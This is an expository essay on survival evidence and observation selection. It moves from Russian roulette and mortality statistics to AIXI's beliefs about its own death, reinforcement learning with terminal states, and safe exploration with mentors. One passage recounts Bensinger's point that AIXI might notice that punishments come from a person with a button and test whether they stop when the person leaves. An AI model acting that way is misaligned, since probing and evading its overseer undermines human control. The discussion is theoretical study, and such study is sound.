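Nobody can test the remaining hypothesis without risking the player's life. The author thought this was worse than the usual problem of justifying predictions from past experience, where a person who assumes that nature is regular can at least find out that she was wrong. But only the player has this problem. If a hundred people become convinced of their immunity and continue to play, anyone watching will soon learn from the number of deaths how reliable that conviction is.

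### Which group to compare oneself with

The player might also estimate her risk by treating herself as a random member of a group, but then she has to choose the group. Readers of *Learning Russian Roulette* tried this with SSA, in a universe large enough to hold many copies of her. If her reference class includes only copies who have survived as many rounds as she has, her survival favours neither hypothesis, as in the hundred-planets case, and she should refuse to play.

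The reader who worked out this result didn't accept it, because such a class would also make it impossible to learn from scientific instruments. Physicists have measured the temperature of the radiation that fills space at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. If the true figure were 3.1, some copies of a physicist in a large enough universe would still read 2.7 by random error. A physicist who compared herself only with copies who had read 2.7 would learn nothing from her measurement. To avoid this, she has to compare herself with all the copies who knew the same things before measuring, whatever they went on to read. In roulette, that class includes everyone who sat down to play, and if the player uses it, her survival is evidence again.

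A similar choice comes up whenever someone applies a statistic to an individual. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, use the example of a life insurer that wants to know how likely a customer, Alice, is to die within a year. The insurer counts how many past customers of similar age, sex, weight and medical history died. No past customer resembles Alice in every way, so the insurer has to allow some differences, and it can then form many groups whose death rates will differ.

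The biologist Stephen Jay Gould faced this choice as a patient. In *The Median Isn't the Message*, Gould (1991) recounts that doctors found in 1982 that he had abdominal mesothelioma, a rare cancer, and that he read that half of patients die within eight months. He asked which half he was likely to be in, though he thought most people would conclude that they would probably be dead in eight months. He was young, his doctors had caught the disease fairly early, and he would have excellent treatment. He also noticed that the survival times had to be lopsided, since nobody could live less than zero months after diagnosis, but some patients lived for years. Because he was about to receive an experimental treatment, even the full range of past results might not apply to him. He died in 2002, about twenty years after the diagnosis.

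Gould had reason to expect that he would do better than the median because he was young and had been diagnosed early, and doctors could check how long other patients with those traits had lived. The roulette player has no such reason if she differs from the people who died only in being herself.

Private knowledge of one's own health can also mislead. Bago d'Uva, Erdogan-Ciftci and colleagues (2017), in *Who Can Predict Their Own Demise?*, compared how likely people in an American survey thought they were to live to 75 with whether they did. Although the respondents had survived every danger so far, their predictions were poor and, on average, too pessimistic, especially among women.

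Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem of choosing a group becomes much less serious when the predictions cover many people. If two statistical models disagree about a large share of a population, researchers can check what happened to the people in dispute, and at least one model will turn out to be wrong. Watching others can't settle the roulette player's question this way, because A and B disagree about only one person and data about everyone else fits both equally well.

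### When the frail die first

The player can learn much more if immunity is a trait that other people might share. Suppose a million people play, and one in a thousand is immune. After 38 rounds, about 1,000 immune players and 979 lucky ones are alive. About 163 of them, or 8%, die in the next round. If nobody were immune, about 980 players would be left after 38 rounds, and about one in six of them would die in the next. Someone who follows the players who survive many rounds can therefore learn whether a substantial share of players are immune, and each player can use that share as her prior.

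This effect is common outside games. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, show how the death rate of a mixed population can fall even though nobody in it becomes safer. In one of their examples, 80% of the population faces a constant hazard of 0.06 and the rest a constant hazard of 0.01. If we measure time in years, the average hazard starts at 5% per year and falls to about 2.2% after 50 years and 1.4% after 75, because the people at higher risk tend to die first. After 75 years, 91% of the survivors belong to the safer group. The same effect may explain why released prisoners are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been free. Each person's risk might stay constant, but those most likely to reoffend do so early.

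Like the twenty thousand agents, a survivor who doesn't know which group she belongs to learns that she was probably one of the safer people all along. This doesn't imply that surviving made her tougher.

The safer group can even be completely immune. Vaupel and Yashin describe a vaccine that protects only some recipients. Nobody can see which ones are protected, but researchers who know the risk for each group can estimate the protected share from how many recipients fall ill and when. A recipient who has stayed healthy through years of exposure can then work out how likely she is to be protected.

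Researchers in Nairobi, who have followed a group of sex workers in the Pumwani district since 1985, may have found natural immunity of this kind. According to *HIV-1 Subtypes and 5′LTR-Leader Sequence Variants Correlate with Seroconversion Status*, more than 73% of the women have HIV. Most of those who were uninfected when they joined caught it within three years, but a few have remained uninfected despite heavy exposure. Some women would escape infection for years by luck, so the researchers looked for other differences. *Microarray Analysis of HIV Resistant Female Sex Workers* reports that differences in condom use, other infections or exposure did not explain the resistance. It compared women who had stayed uninfected for more than seven years with other uninfected women, and found that the first group had a pattern of gene activity that suggested a less active immune system. Unlike the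 roulette player, these women have something in common that researchers can look for in other people.

Differences in sturdiness usually explain much less than this. *Stochasticity, heterogeneity, and variance in longevity in human populations* analyses people born between 1751 and 1899 in several countries. Differences in frailty accounted for no more than 10% of the variance in people's remaining years of life, and for only 4% to 5% when counted from age 40. In the model, the rest was luck, so someone who outlives her friends by ten years has only weak evidence that she was sturdier than they were. The effect of sturdiness should be most visible at very old ages, when only the sturdiest remain and death rates should rise more slowly. *Using a penalized likelihood to detect mortality deceleration* notes that most studies find this slowdown, though researchers can't always detect it.

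Even when survivors are sturdier, they can misjudge the danger. *The Oddity of Heterogeneity* argues that frail smokers die early, so the smokers who reach old age are unusually robust, and their death rate moves closer to that of non-smokers. An 85-year-old smoker may be right to think he tolerates smoking better than most people. But if he judges the danger by comparing the death rates of smokers and non-smokers his own age, he will underestimate how dangerous smoking is for someone starting now.

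## AIXI: an ideal learner that grows sure it will not die

The roulette player had to decide how much prior belief to give the idea that she can't die. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a model of an ideal learner, in 2000. Its definition fixes a prior over every hypothesis that a computer program can express, including hypotheses on which AIXI never dies. Mathematicians can therefore prove what AIXI will come to believe about its own death if it keeps surviving.

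At each step, AIXI chooses an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. It tries to maximize its expected total reward, usually discounting later rewards. A hypothesis about its environment is a program that takes the history so far and gives probabilities for the next percept. A hypothesis whose shortest program is K bits long gets a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ. AIXI predicts with a weighted mixture of all these hypotheses and updates the weights by Bayes's rule.

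No real computer could run AIXI, and AIXI is not part of the world it learns about. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but knows that nothing in the game can change how he thinks. So it is not obvious how AIXI could have beliefs about its own death.

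### Probabilities that add up to less than one

Some programs stop producing output, either because they halt or because they run for ever without printing more. No general procedure can identify all of these programs, so AIXI has to include them in its mixture.

Suppose three programs fit the history so far, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The first prints 0 next, the second prints 1, and the third never prints anything again. The mixture then gives 0 a probability of 1/2 and 1 a probability of 1/4, and the remaining 1/4 goes to no symbol. Mathematicians call a set of predictions like this, whose probabilities may add up to less than one, a semimeasure.

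Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing quarter as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying in this step. AIXI is a rule that turns a history ending in a percept into an action. If no percept arrives, the rule has nothing to work on and the agent never acts again, which seems a natural thing to call death. The hazard at each step is then

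1 − (the sum of the probabilities of all possible percepts).

This definition is very general, because for any sequence of hazards there is a semimeasure with exactly those gaps.

### Why death is worth zero

A more familiar model of death is a state that the agent can never leave, in which it receives the same percept for ever. Martin and colleagues prove that the two models are equivalent for an agent that maximises reward. They take any environment with missing probability and build a second one by adding a "death percept", which gets all the missing probability, repeats for ever once it appears, and carries a reward of zero. Every way of behaving has the same value in both environments.

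The proof follows from how we calculate the value of a way of behaving. We multiply each possible future reward by its probability and its discount, then add up the results. Futures after death add nothing to this sum in either environment, because the first leaves them out and the second gives them rewards of zero.

AIXI therefore acts as if death were worth zero, although nobody chose that number. Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent prefers, but here it can, because the value of death stays at zero. Suppose an agent that knows its environment can choose between a life worth 0.9, a life worth 0.4, and certain death. If the discounts add up to one, subtracting 1 from every reward changes the values of the two lives to −0.1 and −0.6. Death is still worth 0, so it goes from the worst option to the best.

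Martin and colleagues prove this in general for an agent that knows the true environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, as long as some alternative has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever it can. They suggest that designers might use this for safety by building an agent that would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They admit that such an agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a fairly safe way to destroy itself would be hard. A designer can avoid the effect by including the death percept explicitly and shifting its reward along with the others.

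### What AIXI learns by surviving

AIXI doesn't know the true environment, so its estimate of the hazard can change. Suppose the true environment, μ, sometimes kills the agent. Martin and colleagues compare μ with a death-free copy, which we can call σ. They make σ by rescaling μ's percept probabilities at every step so that they add up to one.

For example, suppose μ gives a red light a probability of 0.5 and a green light 0.4, and kills the agent with probability 0.1. In σ, red has a probability of 5/9 and green 4/9. Seeing red multiplies the odds of μ against σ by 0.5 ÷ (5/9), which is 0.9, and seeing green multiplies them by 0.4 ÷ (4/9), which is also 0.9. The odds fall by a tenth either way, because the agent had only a 90% chance of seeing anything in μ.

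This is the whole proof of their first result on learning. Each time AIXI survives a step with hazard h, the odds of the true environment against the death-free copy are multiplied by 1 − h, so they fall whenever it survives a real risk and never rise. The roulette player's odds of being immune grew in the same way. As AIXI survives more danger, it increasingly favours the death-free environment and behaves less like an agent that knows the true one.

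Martin and colleagues find this counterintuitive and attribute it to an observation selection effect, since only the agent's death could favour μ over σ, and the agent can't learn from that. But their equivalence theorem shows that being unable to observe death makes no difference to a survivor's odds. Adding a percept that lets an agent see it has died leaves the probability of every other percept unchanged, so an agent that has not seen the death percept arrives at the same odds as AIXI. Likewise, in the angler's case, it made no difference whether an empty net was visible or fatal.

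The second result is stronger. Whatever the true chance of death, AIXI's estimate of that chance tends to zero along the path it takes. Let ξ be AIXI's mixture. The proof adds up the squared differences between the predictions of ξ and those of σ over all time:

(total expected under μ) ≤ (total expected under σ) ≤ ln 2 × K(σ).

The first inequality holds because σ is a rescaling of μ, and rescaling can only raise the probability of a history. The second is a theorem of Solomonoff's about universal prediction. A mixture that includes σ can't keep making bad predictions in a world that follows σ, because each bad prediction shifts weight towards σ. The total is finite because K(σ), the length of the shortest program for σ, is finite. The differences must therefore shrink to zero. Since the predictions of σ add up to one, the sum of ξ's predictions must approach one. The estimated chance of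 death is one minus this sum, so it approaches zero.

### The path and the cliff

This result covers only the actions that the agent takes. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". They imagine an agent beside a cliff, with one action that keeps it safe and another that sends it over the edge to certain death. As long as it never jumps, it faces no risk, so μ and σ assign the same probabilities to everything it sees and the odds between them do not change. The agent continues to believe that the fall might kill it.

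They add that AIXI can become sure it is immortal by taking risks and surviving, but this doesn't follow in general. Suppose the path along the cliff kills a walker one time in 100, and the agent has survived 1,000 walks. Its survival favours a world without any deaths over the true one by about 23,000 to 1. It equally favours a world in which the path is harmless but jumping off the cliff still kills. More walks can't change the odds between these two harmless-path worlds, so the agent's belief about jumping still depends on their prior weights.

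*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that this is a general problem for agents that plan with a learned model. Even a model that perfectly predicts its training data can be wrong about actions the data don't include. Planning makes the problem worse, because an agent searching for the best action tends to favor actions that its model is too optimistic about.

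AIXI might also not stay away from the edge. An agent that knows the truth and has positive rewards will not jump, but AIXI starts with only its prior. In his 2014 dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger points out that AIXI might suspect a large reward at the bottom and jump to find out. One character suggests punishing AIXI increasingly as it gets closer to the edge. Bensinger answers that AIXI may notice that the punishments come from a person with a button, and test whether they stop when the person leaves.

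### What "with probability 1" means for a mortal agent

Martin and colleagues state their second result as a limit that holds with probability 1 in the true environment. In a dangerous world, most agents don't live long enough to become convinced that they are safe, so the result doesn't mean that almost every agent there will end up believing this.

If the hazard is 1/10 at every step, the chance of surviving 100 steps is about 1 in 38,000, and the chance of surviving forever is zero. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove that every semimeasure corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over histories that end and histories that don't. With a constant hazard of 1/10, that distribution assigns all its probability to histories that end.

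A limit over infinite time makes sense only on a history that never ends. Such histories have a total probability of zero, and the theorem allows exceptions with probability zero. The theorem is therefore true, but it would be equally true that AIXI's estimate of the hazard tends to one, or to a half. The proof has the same weakness. It begins with an average over the true environment, to which dead agents contribute nothing. At a hazard of 1/10, that average shrinks to zero even if the few survivors never change their estimates.

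The theorem does have content when an agent has some chance of living for ever. Suppose the hazard is 1/4 in the first step, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving every step is then exactly 1/2. But the true hazard also tends to zero here, so an agent whose estimate does the same is right. In general, an agent can have a positive chance of surviving infinitely many steps only if the hazards add up to a finite total, which requires them to tend to zero. Apart from histories with a total probability of zero, the true hazard tends to zero for every agent that lives for ever.

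The result is more informative if we state it for agents that have survived so far. The middle of the proof already bounds the errors in a world that follows σ. If the hazard at each step is the same on every history, agents that have survived n steps see what agents in σ would see, with the same frequencies. So nearly all agents that have survived a constant hazard for long enough will estimate that the hazard is close to zero, and they will be wrong. Like the ten unlucky survivors among the twenty thousand agents, they will have reasoned correctly from misleading evidence.

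Even this version needs care if some histories are more dangerous than others. Suppose a coin toss sends each agent into either a safe corridor or one with a 1/10 chance of death per step. In the death-free copy σ, half the agents stay in the dangerous corridor, whereas in the true environment only about 1 in 195 of those alive after 50 steps is there. A typical survivor that thinks its corridor is safe is therefore correct, but the same belief would be wrong for half the agents in σ.

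The bound is also far too loose to matter for most mortal agents. If the shortest program for σ has 1,000 bits, the squared errors can add up to 693. AIXI's predictions could then be off by 0.1 on tens of thousands of steps, while an agent with a hazard of 1/10 lives for about ten steps. AIXI may learn much faster than the bound requires, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### How much depends on the prior

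Martin and colleagues assume that the death-free copy is among the agent's hypotheses. They consider this a mild assumption for AIXI, whose mixture includes every hypothesis of the relevant kind. Even without the copy, the result is hard to avoid, because AIXI would still have hypotheses with hazards of one in a thousand, one in a million, and so on, and survival would shift its belief toward the smaller ones. Likewise, the estimate from Laplace's rule tends to zero even though the uniform prior gives no weight to a hazard of exactly zero. The estimate stops short of zero only if the prior sets a floor. For example, an agent that considers only hazards of 1/2 and 1/10 will never estimate a hazard below 1/10.

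If the death-free copy has a small prior, the agent takes longer to become sure it will not die, and most agents in danger die first. If the true environment is computable, we can usually turn its program into one for the copy by adding an instruction to rescale the probabilities. Suppose this takes 20 bits. The copy's prior is then at least about a millionth of the true environment's. If it is that small, an agent in the true environment has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of living until it considers the two equally likely, for the same reason that few ordinary roulette players live long enough to think they are immune.

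At the cliff, death is certain, so there are no surviving outcomes whose probabilities the copy could scale up. Besides the instruction to rescale, its program must therefore specify what the agent would see after jumping. This could make the copy less probable, but the agent will never gather evidence about it unless it jumps.

Bensinger thinks the prior errs in the other direction, because for any program that produces AIXI's past observations and then stops, a simpler one produces the same observations and continues. If so, AIXI may favour a death-free world before it has survived anything, and the one-in-a-million limit no longer applies. In a world where machines do break, the prior would then make AIXI's estimates of the danger too low on average.

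This argument is strong for a death that comes without warning at one particular moment, since a program needs extra bits to specify the moment. It is weaker for a constant hazard, which takes only a few bits to describe however long the agent lives. It is weaker still if death follows from laws that explain everything else the agent has seen, because a program then needs extra bits to exempt the agent from those laws. One reader of the dialogue asked Bensinger why he was so sure that a mistaken view of oneself must be simpler than a correct one.

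The roulette player could watch other people die, but another reader doubted that this would help AIXI. If AIXI saw an anvil crush an identical machine, its own percepts would continue, so the event would be just another observation. A third reader proposed connecting several such machines so that each could read the others' inputs. When an anvil hit one, the rest would receive garbage from it and might infer that anvils ruin a machine's input. That seems possible, and it would teach them to avoid anvils. But they would still have seen only bad percepts, never an absence of percepts. Each machine's evidence would fit equally well with the hypothesis that every machine except itself can stop receiving percepts.

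### Missing probability as ignorance

All these results depend on reading the missing probability as a chance of dying. Hutter co-wrote the 2016 paper built on this reading, but in *Value Under Ignorance* he and Wyeth write that they know of no strong arguments for it. The probability is missing because some programs stop making predictions, and a program might stop when nothing threatens the agent. They think it is equally natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next.

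On their view, a semimeasure stands for a family of ordinary probability distributions, each of which divides the missing probability among the possible continuations in a different way. To choose an action, the agent needs a rule for dealing with the whole family. They study a rule that judges each option by the distribution that makes it look worst.

They illustrate the standard approach with a "perilous" environment. In each step, the agent chooses either action 1, which gives a reward of 1, or action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The reward in step t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ. An agent that always chooses action 1 gets a total of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. One that always chooses action 2 receives its reward in step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so its expected total is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, which makes the safe action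 better.

If the missing probability means ignorance, the answer depends on the worst continuation the agent considers possible. If rewards of zero are possible, the worst continuation is zero for ever, which is worth the same as death, and action 2 is again worth 2/3. But the only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2. The worst continuation is then a reward of 1 for ever, and always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3. A further option is to rescale the probabilities so that nothing is missing, as in the death-free copy. These are the values under each approach, before and after subtracting 1 from every possible reward:

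| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Action 1, rewards lowered by 1 | Action 2, rewards lowered by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case, zero originally possible | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case, lowest reward originally 1 | 1 | 4/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Only the agent in the first row changes its preference when the rewards change. An agent that treats the gap as ignorance expects the lowest possible reward there, and that reward changes with the others. It therefore has no reason to seek an ending merely because its rewards are negative. The result about suicidal agents comes from the death reading, which fixes the value of an ending at zero. A drawback of the worst-case rule is that the agent's choice can depend on whether zero is a possible reward, even if it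 never receives that reward.

Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies pessimism, and they suggest looking for a principled way to rescale instead. Wyeth is a little more favourable to pessimism in *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post announcing the paper, presenting the results as one piece of evidence that pessimism may be natural under ignorance while adding that the implications need more study. In their paper on embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter describe an advantage of rescaling for prediction. Suppose every second bit in a sequence copies the one before it, and an adversary chooses the other bits. The original mixture can fail to learn the copying rule, but the rescaled one always learns it.

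Rescaling also removes death from the agent's beliefs, since it leaves no chance that the history will end. *Law without law* (Müller, 2019) explores what would follow if the world itself worked somewhat like this. Müller's theory takes the probabilities of universal induction as the real chances of what an observer will experience next. If a meteorite has a 99% chance of hitting Bob, his friend Alice should expect to see him die. But Bob must go on to experience something, so his own future doesn't include the death that Alice expects to see. Müller calls this subjective immortality, but he warns that Bob's survival with his memories intact is probably an artefact, because this version of the theory can't describe forgetting.

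If the gap means ignorance, the two results on learning remain true but are no longer about death. Programs that stop producing output lose weight to programs that continue, so AIXI's predictions become more complete. Suwandi's work uses only predictions that add up to one, so it doesn't settle which reading is right. Suwandi notes that anyone who extends the work to semimeasures will have to choose between the two readings.

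An agent that treats the gap as ignorance can still have beliefs about being destroyed, but only as predictions about percepts. It might expect that after an anvil falls on its machine, its cameras will show black forever and its actions will have no effect, like the imagined ghost in the argument about planning ahead. Suppose one of AIXI's hypotheses gives this a 1/10 chance of happening at each step. Each step in which AIXI can still see and act then reduces the odds of that hypothesis by a tenth, relative to an otherwise identical hypothesis in which it never happens. Survival is therefore evidence of safety on this reading too. The agent can also learn from partial damage that it survives and remembers, such as a broken camera or a motor that stops responding.

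## Reinforcement learning: when the training process outlives the agent

AIXI has a single life, and nobody else keeps a record of it. Few real learning programs are in that position. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually favours the actions that brought more reward. Programmers usually train it in episodes, such as games or simulated walks. If a simulated robot falls off a cliff, the episode ends, but the training algorithm keeps running. It records the fall, adjusts the rule that controls the robot, and starts a new episode. No robot acts again after falling, but after enough falls the algorithm produces one that keeps away from the edge.

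### How an algorithm counts a death

Many of these algorithms estimate the value of each action, which is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. They count later rewards for less, multiplying them by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. After every step, the algorithm moves its old estimate a little towards a target. If the agent received a reward r and arrived in a new state, the target is

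r + γ × (estimated value of the new state).

If the step killed the agent, no rewards follow, so the target is just r. Programmers call such a step a terminal transition.

Suppose an action pays 1 every time and kills the agent with probability 0.1. If γ is 0.99 and the agent always takes this action, its value V satisfies

V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.9 × V,

which makes V about 9.2. The algorithm doesn't need to estimate the hazard separately. One target in ten leaves out the future, and averaging the targets does the rest.

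Now suppose the fatal transitions are missing from the data, perhaps because each robot keeps its own log and records a step only after seeing what came next. The equation becomes V = 1 + 0.99 × V, and the same action seems to be worth 100. A safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 at every step forever is worth 50, so an algorithm will choose it when the data are complete but will choose the dangerous action when the deaths are missing. Even losing half of the deaths raises the estimate from 9.2 to about 16.

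More data of this kind doesn't help. If a thousand robots repeat the dangerous action until they die, they survive about 9,000 steps in total and die on another 1,000. Their logs contain only the safe steps, because a step is logged only if the robot survives it. An analyst who pooled the logs and applied Laplace's rule would therefore put the hazard at about 1 in 9,000, an example of survivorship bias. The analyst could still find the true hazard by noticing that all thousand logs end.

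The record of a death can be very short. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) describes Safe-CRL, a method that trains agents to reach goals without failing and gives them only one bit of information about each failure. Safe-CRL agents survived longer on average than those of rival methods in all 12 test tasks. In four tasks with a humanoid body, the algorithm's predicted survival rose during training roughly in step with measured survival.

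### Deaths and time limits

Researchers also end episodes at a time limit. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface for reinforcement learning, calls a real ending "termination" and an arbitrary cutoff "truncation". An agent can earn no more reward after termination, but it could have earned more after truncation, so in that case the learning target should still include the estimated value of the last state. For example, a simulated driver should plan for exactly ten laps if the race is ten laps long, but it should drive as though the race continues if researchers just stop the simulation after ten.

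An algorithm that confuses deaths with cutoffs can underestimate or overestimate an action's value. Suppose a harmless action earns a reward of 1 per step, so that it is worth 100, and researchers stop every episode after 100 steps. If the algorithm treats the cutoff as a death and the agent can't see a clock, one step in 100 will seem fatal, and the estimated value will fall to about 50. If the algorithm treats real deaths as cutoffs, it adds the value of rewards the agent will never receive, and the dangerous action can appear to be worth 100.

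*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses a small grid with two goals to show the effect of treating cutoffs as deaths. The agent failed to learn the best behaviour for unlimited time, but an algorithm that kept counting the value of the last state avoided the problem. Another mistake comes from how programs store their data. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes fast code for these calculations, points out that the next state in memory after a cutoff belongs to a new episode, so its value can't be used to estimate the future of the old one. If a program made this mistake after a death, the data would show the agent returning unharmed to the start.

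### What a population can learn

Natural selection can also adapt a population to a danger even if no animal learns of it. Suppose a plant kills one in ten of the animals that eat it in each generation, before they can breed. Those animals learn nothing, and the survivors may conclude that the plant is good food. Suppose also that a taste for the plant is inherited, that 99% of the animals start with it, and that animals with and without it are otherwise equally successful. The odds that an animal has the taste then fall by a tenth in every generation. After 44 generations fewer than half of the animals eat the plant, and after 88 fewer than 1% do.

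This is the same arithmetic as Bayes's rule. The share of each type corresponds to the prior, and its chance of surviving to breed to the likelihood. The roulette player had to calculate for herself how likely she was to be immune, but here the deaths change the shares directly, and the animals can avoid the plant without knowing it is poisonous.

Selection only responds to differences in how many descendants animals leave, so it does little to adapt them to dangers that strike after they have finished breeding and raising their young. If an eruption kills a whole species at once, no population remains for selection to change, and a species that has escaped such eruptions is in the same position as Jack was. Similarly, a training process can learn from the deaths of a million simulated robots, but not from the destruction of the only computer it runs on.

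### Exploring with one life

A robot outside the laboratory may get no second attempt. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) compares agents that are regularly reset to the start with agents that are never reset. An agent without resets is certain to fail eventually if its risk of failure per step never falls below some fixed positive level. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per step, it has a 90% chance of surviving 100 steps, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000, and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000. If it is reset every 100 steps, the chance of failure in each episode stays at about 10%, and a failure only ends that episode early. To have any chance of surviving for ever without resets, an agent must at some point stop taking substantial risks, even if this leaves some actions untried.

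Most theoretical work on learning avoids this problem by assumption. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) explains that guarantees for learning without resets usually need a structural assumption, such as that an agent can get from any state to any other. Under that assumption, no mistake is permanent. Researchers can drop it if they compare the agent only with what was still possible along its own path. But Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that this standard counts an agent in a permanent trap as successful, because every action there is equally bad.

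They illustrate the difficulty with a choice they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which, so no learning method can guarantee a good result.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that meeting even the forgiving standard can destroy an agent. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program can describe, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position. They prove that any such agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become unable to bring about its own destruction, which they call being incapacitated.

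The proof shows that the agent has to try everything. Suppose it stands near a cliff and stops jumping after some number of attempts, possibly none. Everything it has seen fits a world in which the next jump would bring the highest possible reward forever. A computer program can describe that world, so the agent must do well there too and must eventually try the next jump. This holds however often it has already jumped, so as long as it keeps getting opportunities, it will keep jumping until a jump destroys it. If each jump destroys it with probability at least ε, it survives n jumps with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero.

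The theorem assumes that the real world offers no "heaven", meaning that the agent's prospects never approach receiving the highest possible reward forever. Without this assumption, an agent already in heaven would have nothing to gain from exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the known agents of this kind explore enough for the same result to hold even if a heaven exists. An agent can also escape destruction by becoming incapacitated, but this usually means losing many other abilities. Cohen and colleagues give the example of mental hospitals, which know that even a pen gives a patient the means of self-destruction.

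The jumper dies because the standard forbids it from leaving any possibility untested for ever, not because surviving has made it too confident. Even if it correctly believed that a jump was 99.9% likely to kill it, it would still have to jump eventually. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he had to accept that he might be missing a great opportunity.

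AIXI doesn't meet this standard, because it may stop exploring once the likely benefit is too small. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example with a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other has an even chance of never giving any reward; otherwise, it gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 per step from then on. Trying the second action once at the start is worthwhile. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103, and the expected gain from another attempt is less than the reward the agent would give up. The agent may then abandon an action that would have given more reward later, but that is a reasonable sacrifice for staying alive in a dangerous world.

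### Asking somebody who knows

An agent with one life can also learn from a mentor who already knows how to avoid the dangers. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It usually takes the action that seems best, but sometimes lets the mentor choose, more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of letting the mentor choose tends to zero, and that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's.

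They tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee can still destroy itself by taking an action it wrongly believes is best.

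In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how an agent can limit its total chance of causing a catastrophe while asking a mentor for help less and less often. They first show that, in the worst case, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. To prove this, they divide the possible situations into many small sections. In each section one of two actions is slightly risky, and learning which one it is reveals nothing about the other sections. The agent therefore has to guess in most sections, and the small risks add up.

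This happens even though they assume that advice carries over between similar situations. Specifically, they assume that copying what the mentor did in a situation at distance D from the present one adds at most L × D to the risk, for some constant L. They get a positive result by also assuming that the mentor's way of choosing actions belongs to a class simple enough to learn. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to agents that also have to earn rewards and whose actions can permanently change the world.

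First, an ordinary learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do and checks a random sample of its predictions by asking, which limits how often the agent acts wrongly. Second, before acting on a prediction, the agent looks through the past situations in which it asked the mentor because the case was unfamiliar, and finds the most similar one in which the mentor chose that action. If even this situation is too different, the agent asks for help. This limits how much each wrong action can add to the risk.

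Suppose one number describes each situation and the agent faces 100 million decisions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, which can be large, the agent asks for help about a million times and acts wrongly about 100 times. Each wrong action adds at most about 1 in 10,000 to the chance of catastrophe, so together they add at most about 1%. As the number of decisions grows, both this added risk and the share of decisions that need help tend to zero.

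The guarantee is much weaker when a situation takes more numbers to describe. With ten numbers, the same calculation gives 43% for both the added risk and the share of questions. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and nobody has a reliable way to detect every unfamiliar situation.

The mentor only has to show what it would do in the situation the agent asks about, before the agent acts. It doesn't have to know the probability of a catastrophe or the best possible action. But the guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor is reckless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps not use such an agent if they can't find a mentor who is almost always safe. A good mentor's knowledge may have come from deaths that the agent never saw,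 such as those in the accidents that led to the rules a driving instructor teaches.

### Caution without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that has no mentor but can choose in each round to do nothing instead of following its policy. The policy works in familiar situations but could do unlimited damage in unfamiliar ones. Doing nothing always gives a reward of zero, but it doesn't reveal what reward the policy would have received.

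An agent that experiments by always acting in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. But caution can leave the agent with nothing to learn from. Suppose every situation is very unfamiliar and the policy is equally likely to be always good or always harmful. Acting then risks great harm, but an agent that keeps abstaining never finds out whether it is missing a reward in every round.

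Liaw and Plaut's algorithm learns only in a region around the situations it knows, and stops acting wherever the evidence shows that acting is harmful. This works under their assumption that rewards change gradually from one situation to the next. The agent can then treat a small loss as a sign of larger losses further from what it knows, much as a survivor can learn from a near miss. The 2025 method with a mentor doesn't use such signs. Plaut and colleagues suggest adding them in future work, and give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after serious but nonfatal food poisoning.

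### When people interrupt the agent

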